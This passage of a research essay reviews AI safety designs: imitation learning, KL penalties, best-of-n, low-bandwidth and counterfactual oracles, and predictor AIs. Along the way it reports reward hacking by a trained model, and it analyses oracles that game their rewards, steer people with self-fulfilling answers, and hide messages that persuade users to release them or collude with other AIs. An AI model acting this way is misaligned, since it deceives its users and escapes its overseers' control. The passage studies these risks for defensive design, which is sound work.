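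They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human, assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is in the set, an action the human would never take gets a probability of zero. This would be an excellent base for Armstrong's scheme, but nobody knew how to build a practical version.

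Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), also defend the safety of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human. They answer six objections. One is that an advanced predictor needs a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize power to predict better. They reply that this part has only ever seen its choices have effects inside the computation, so the simplest model it could form of those effects would give it no reason to act on the outside world.

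The two papers are compatible because the argument for safety is about a system that only imitates. The chatbot is such a system when Armstrong's AI is off, provided its developers haven't also trained it to pursue rewards, as they have with most current chatbots. When the AI is on, an optimiser searches everything the chatbot might say, so people can receive an answer that the chatbot would almost never give on its own.

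The argument is also less reassuring about smaller harms, such as ruinous financial advice. Many people have given such advice, so a good imitator of people will sometimes give it too.

### Staying close to a base model in practice

Later work has clarified what staying close to a base model can and can't do. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could get full marks by writing its own test function, which didn't have to test anything. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, it cheated this way on 49.8% of problems, and on 53.6% when a prompt explicitly forbade it.

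An ordinary KL penalty cut the cheating to zero but lost most of the benefit of training, with accuracy rising from 38.0% to only 40.7%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty. Zhao and colleagues then applied the penalty only to the model's behaviour under its default prompt, leaving it freer under the prompt used for training. Cheating fell to 0.2% and accuracy reached 44.2%. This is encouraging, although it concerns one small model and one loophole. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate did better than a KL penalty across a range of experiments.

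Too much optimisation can also make advice worse even if the AI has no malice. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models on an imperfect reward while tracking a "true" one. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

Best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and a scoring program chooses one, has a similar problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that performance gets worse once n passes a critical point, because errors in the scoring start to determine which answer is chosen. In their experiments, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew. They also designed a more pessimistic selection method that doesn't get worse as n grows. For Armstrong's adviser, this means a longer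 list of candidate answers is not always better, even if every answer on it is harmless.

Best-of-n has an important advantage over a KL budget, however, because it limits how much more likely any text can become, while a KL budget only limits an average. Choosing from a thousand answers can make a text at most a thousand times as likely. The divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, a known limit that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses. For a thousand answers this is about 5.9 nats. An AI allowed to diverge by 5.9 nats in any way it chose could send a particular text one time in five, even if the chatbot would write it only once in ten trillion answers.

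This matters most when a few rare answers have extremely high scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of such cases, best-of-n avoids the severe failures that training with a KL penalty can produce. If someone built the chatbot version today, it would be safer to let the AI choose from answers the chatbot has already written than to let it write its own answer that resembles the chatbot's.

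### A chatbot that beats champion debaters

Armstrong could reasonably treat the chatbots of 2015 as harmless, since they could barely hold a conversation. His defence of the brain emulation also relied on its being weak. Today's chatbots are more capable, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. In another experiment, people could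 give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. This supports Armstrong's condition that the output should be short, though even the limited AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

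The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This makes lasting influence less of a worry, but a person needs to be persuaded only once to make a disastrous investment. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as much as true ones.

The fact that a chatbot could have written a message is therefore no longer much evidence that the message is harmless. The designers would now have to test the chatbot almost as carefully as the AI it stands in for, though none of this shows that a chatbot could start a catastrophe with one message.

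One benefit of a stronger chatbot is that its advice succeeds more often. If the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, looking only at the successes can multiply the risk of harm by at most 10 instead of 1,000. But a chatbot that is better at giving good advice is probably also better at giving harmful advice that works. An older, weaker chatbot succeeds less often, so using one lowers the limit on harm only if its rate of harmful answers falls by a larger factor than its success rate.

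## Choosing questions and answer lists for an oracle

In the October post, the list of a thousand stocks made it unclear whether the AI had chosen the company, because a random picker could have named the same one. A fixed list also leaves an oracle little room to do harm if its designers have already examined every answer on it, even when everyone knows that the AI made the choice. Over the next few years, Armstrong developed this idea into a design with no random picker and no impact penalty.

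### From three answers to a thousand

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already considered one that could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". They warned that even this oracle could steer people through its answers. If a company asks whether a new drug is safe, a false "yes" may be enough to get the drug sold. The restriction also weakens as people ask more questions, because twenty answers in a row can form about 3.5 billion different sequences.

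In *AI safety*, a set of slides from 2016, Armstrong assumed that an oracle lies by default and asked which questions are still safe. One of his suggestions was to ask multiple-choice questions, provided people can check the answer. In the example, a "Verifiable Selective Oracle" has a numbered list of 1,000 companies, with Google first, Unilever second and Mars last, and its whole output is "#3". Armstrong proposed using such an oracle to pick stocks, select projects for funding, and choose among investigations that people had already approved.

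A bare number leaves no room for a sales pitch, so the fluency that helped chatbots out-persuade champion debaters would be useless here.

Elsewhere, the slides still included the version of the impact penalty that exempts the AI's message. That exemption is much less dangerous when the message is one of a thousand numbers that people have agreed to act on.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke developed the idea into the low-bandwidth oracle. The designers write a list L of permitted answers and leave out any that would be dangerous to act on. The oracle picks one answer, o, and its owners act on it. Once the results are in, they rank the answers from best to worst. If r(o) is the rank of the oracle's choice and |L| is the length of the list, the reward is

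R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

R is a reward here, but it was a penalty in the 2015 scheme. With a thousand stocks, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the stock that rises most, 997/999 for the third best, and 0 for the worst. A random pick gets 0.5 on average. The reward depends only on the stocks' ranking, so it is the same whether the best stock doubles or rises tenfold.

The oracle is also rewarded for one answer at a time. The episode ends after the reward, and only then can anyone ask another question. If the reward depended on a series of answers, the oracle might earn more in total by giving a poor answer now that made later questions easier. The designers have to build or train the oracle to optimize only for the current episode's reward, and they may not succeed.

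Ranking every answer is impractical if trying each one costs money. Armstrong's example is a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The oracle names team A, the funder picks team B at random, and both get money for a year. The oracle earns its reward if the funder then judges that A did better. If B is equally likely to be any of the other projects, the chance that A beats it is (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1), which equals the reward from a full ranking. The funder can therefore reward rank on average while paying for only two projects. The judges should not know which team the oracle chose, but even if they don't, the oracle may favour a team that is good at impressing judges.

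This design keeps the answer list from the 2015 scheme, but safety now depends on what is on the list and how the reward works. The designers no longer have to hide whether the AI is on, estimate a base rate or compare two whole worlds. However, they lose the 2015 scheme's penalty, so nothing penalises the AI for choosing a bad answer that they failed to spot. That penalty was also meant to discourage the AI from breaking out of its box, whereas this design relies on the box to hold until the episode ends.

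### Answers that make themselves true

People who act on an answer can change which answer is right. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system would then be scored as fully accurate.

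Armstrong and O'Rorke say a good multiple-choice question should be "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would have come first without the oracle must still come first when the oracle announces it. Suppose three stocks would rise by 10%, 8% and 3% over the year, and a tip from the oracle adds 6 points to whichever stock it names. Naming the best stock lifts it to 16%, so it stays first and the question meets the condition. But naming the second-best lifts that one to 14%, which also beats the other two. The oracle earns the full reward either way, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two it will choose.

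The condition therefore ensures that a truthful answer earns the maximum score, but a different answer may earn it too. This is tolerable if the list contains only ordinary stocks, since the worst the oracle can do is recommend an ordinary stock. Some questions fail the condition. For example, if drivers ask which road will be emptiest tomorrow and all take whichever road the oracle names, that road won't be the emptiest.

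In 2019 Armstrong simulated several oracles facing this problem. Each oracle predicted a number between −5 and 5, its prediction influenced the actual number, and its loss was its squared error. Armstrong also made 2.5 a cheat, a prediction that earned a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking the user.

One oracle ignored its own influence and predicted the average of past results. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, which matched the average result, but individual results varied widely, so the expected loss was 16. In the other runs it got stuck at −5, with a loss of 9. Another oracle tested every multiple of 0.1, found the cheat, and used it from then on. An oracle limited to the eleven whole numbers settled on −2 or −3, with a loss of about 1.

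The short list worked here partly because Armstrong put the cheat between two whole numbers. If it had been at 2, the restricted oracle would have found it as well. A short list is less likely to include a harmful answer by accident, but someone still has to check the answers.

### Two safe answers together

Asking for a longer answer in pieces can produce messages that nobody has checked, even if each piece was checked separately. For example, one oracle could supply the first five bits of a ten-bit answer and another the last five. Each oracle chooses from only 32 options, but together they can produce 1,024 messages.

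If people can verify the first half by itself, they can run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. If they can't judge either half until they have both, the two oracles could each supply part of a message that persuades its readers to release the oracles, and both would gain far more reward than from an honest answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

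### The counterfactual oracle

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of the answer. It gets a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Suppose investors want to know F, the price of a share in a month. After the oracle makes its prediction, a random device hides it from everyone perhaps one time in a hundred, an event called an erasure, or E. After an erasure, an automated system waits a month and scores the hidden prediction against the actual price. The other 99 times, the investors read the prediction and the oracle gets no reward, whatever it wrote.

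Armstrong's slides give a suitable scoring rule. If M is the oracle's prediction, the reward is 2MF − M² after an erasure and zero otherwise. The expected reward after an erasure is

2M × E(F|E) − M²

which is highest when M = E(F|E), the expected price given that nobody reads the prediction. If that price is 50, predicting 50 earns 2,500 on average and predicting 60 earns 2,400. Predicting 0 in order to bankrupt the company earns nothing, because the prediction can only cause a bankruptcy if people read it, and then there is no reward. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with a diagram of causes. The world in which people read the answer no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

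In Armstrong's 2019 simulation, a counterfactual oracle's prediction was erased unread on one turn in ten, and the oracle learned only from those turns. It settled on 1, the correct average when nobody saw its prediction, and did not use the cheat. But by the simulation's formula, the average would be 2 if people read a prediction of 1, so the prediction would be wrong for its users.

Users can also cause a problem by asking again after an erasure, because if they read the second answer, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without advice. One reader suggested that the oracle should assume all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong preferred to limit repeat questions, because with a 1% chance of erasure, three answers in a row would be erased only one time in a million, and the oracle would be predicting how people behave when frustrated by such an unlikely series of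 erasures.

Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward, or whether a system that just predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Armstrong replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that a predictor is enough. Its record of past observations includes a special symbol after every erasure. To get a counterfactual answer, the users ask what would come next if that symbol had just appeared. They can also ask without the symbol and compare the two predictions. A large gap indicates that reading the answer would greatly change the outcome.

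### A contest for good questions

Both designs restrict what people can usefully ask, so in 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and informative questions, with entries due by the end of August. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* named the winners almost a year later. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, won the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle. One winning suggestion was to ask it for the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period. After an erasure, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would measure how closely the oracle's versions matched them. If there was no erasure, the researchers would get the oracle's versions early.

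Armstrong thought the best entries for this design all had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. This returns to the 2015 idea of an AI that gives advice a human could have given, except that the humans now occasionally have to do the work.

William_S, who shared the low-bandwidth prize with Wei Dai, proposed giving the oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, its users pick another at random, and they spend equal time on both. The oracle earns its reward if its choice proves more useful. This suits the design very well, since a misleading choice mostly just wastes the users' time. It could do more harm if it drew attention away from a fatal flaw that nobody looked for again.

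Wei Dai's winning entry was to ask where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. The permitted answers combine coordinates on Earth with places to search, such as a basement or a browser history. Coordinates accurate to ten metres would give about 1.5 trillion locations on land, or 40 bits, without counting the choice of what to search. Nobody could examine that many answers one at a time. The police could still limit the harm by deciding beforehand how intrusive a search may be, but the safety would then come more from their rules than from having a short list.

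| Question | Suitable design | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these stocks will rise most? | Low-bandwidth | Buy too little to move the price. |
| Which weakness in this plan should we study? | Low-bandwidth | Compare the choice with a random one. |
| Which team should we fund? | Either | Fund a random rival, or two random teams after an erasure. |
| What will rainfall be next month? | Counterfactual | Score the hidden answers automatically. |
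| What would researchers write about this problem? | Counterfactual | Make sure they do the work after an erasure. |
| Which policy will be best over fifty years? | Neither | The result comes too late to reward a single answer. |

### Who else could reward the oracle

The contest also produced a serious objection to the counterfactual oracle. A reader called cousin_it earned $150 for pointing out what *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* calls the "bucket chain" flaw. The design assumes that after an erasure, nothing depends on what the oracle wrote except its score. But suppose the oracle is predicting an event two days away, and an unfriendly AI will take over in one day. That AI could find the hidden prediction and make it come true, or give the oracle the maximum reward.

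In exchange, it would want the prediction to contain a message that leads people to build an unfriendly AI sooner whenever they do read it. An oracle running a day earlier, whose forecast covers the arrival of that earlier AI, could then make the same deal, and so on back through any series of oracles with overlapping forecasts. The unfriendly AI has to be willing to accept a loss in its own world for the sake of a world where the erasure didn't happen, which only some theories of rational choice recommend.

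Armstrong accepted the objection and admitted that there was no clean solution. He suggested changing the question so that each oracle predicts what would happen if both its own answer and those of all oracles with overlapping forecasts vanished. He also suggested forecasting only a few minutes ahead, which would leave an unfriendly AI very little time to take over and return any favours it owed. A third option was to set a date that no oracle's forecast may cross, which would break the chain at that point.

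At first the chain seemed only to hasten an unfriendly AI that was coming anyway. Armstrong later pointed out that two counterfactual oracles might create such an AI themselves, if each hid in its answer a design for an AI that would reward the other. Low-bandwidth oracles could do something similar if each contributed a few bits. Whether this happens depends on how the oracles reason about each other and on the security around them. The risk is remote for a single weak oracle forecasting tomorrow's rainfall, but it matters more in the world the contest entries imagine, where many people regularly consult very capable oracles.

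### Predictors with nothing to choose

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues address the same problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without pursuing goals. They cite Armstrong and O'Rorke for the point that even a question-answering system acts on the world indirectly. A system that aims for long-term accuracy benefits from making the world more predictable. If several predictions would each come true once announced, it can in effect choose which one happens.

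Their later design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), is meant to keep such motives out of training by ruling out any training signal from what happens after people start using the system. Developers are not even allowed to choose between saved versions of the model based on which made better predictions in use. This is stricter than Armstrong's rule, which lets results count after an erasure.

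However, training an oracle only on historical data may not determine which policy it learns. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that several policies can fit the data equally well. One might predict the real world, including the effects of its own answer, while another predicts a world without that answer. If the answers had no influence on the historical data, developers can't tell from good performance on it which of the two they have built.

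One proposed use of Scientist AI keeps its answers very short. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent tries to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a separate program compares the estimates with preset limits before allowing the installation. Because the predictor supplies only numbers, it can't argue for the patch, though a false number could still let a harmful patch through.

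Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions in general because they assume that people will never read the answer. Once people have read it, that assumption is false and the answer describes the wrong world. Armstrong had conceded much the same when he announced the contest. Heitzig would let the answer influence people but would not let the oracle choose which self-fulfilling answer to give.

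In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. An answer of 10% or 90% would make itself true, and so would 80%, but only precariously. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of picking one, and it works out the set by a fixed rule. It starts with the chance of success if it gives no information, adds the chance that would result if people acted on that figure, and continues until acting on any part of the set leads to a result already in it. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, and that it is a single number when the answer has no effect on the outcome.

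The rule is easy to apply when the answers are intervals and a more confident forecast never lowers the chance of success. If the founder's chance without any forecast is 50%, repeated announcements would push it down to 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 50%", which leaves out the self-fulfilling 90%. Heitzig's variant includes every self-fulfilling value, so it would give "10% to 90%" here. The oracle then has no choice left to abuse, but the founder learns very little about whether to start the company.
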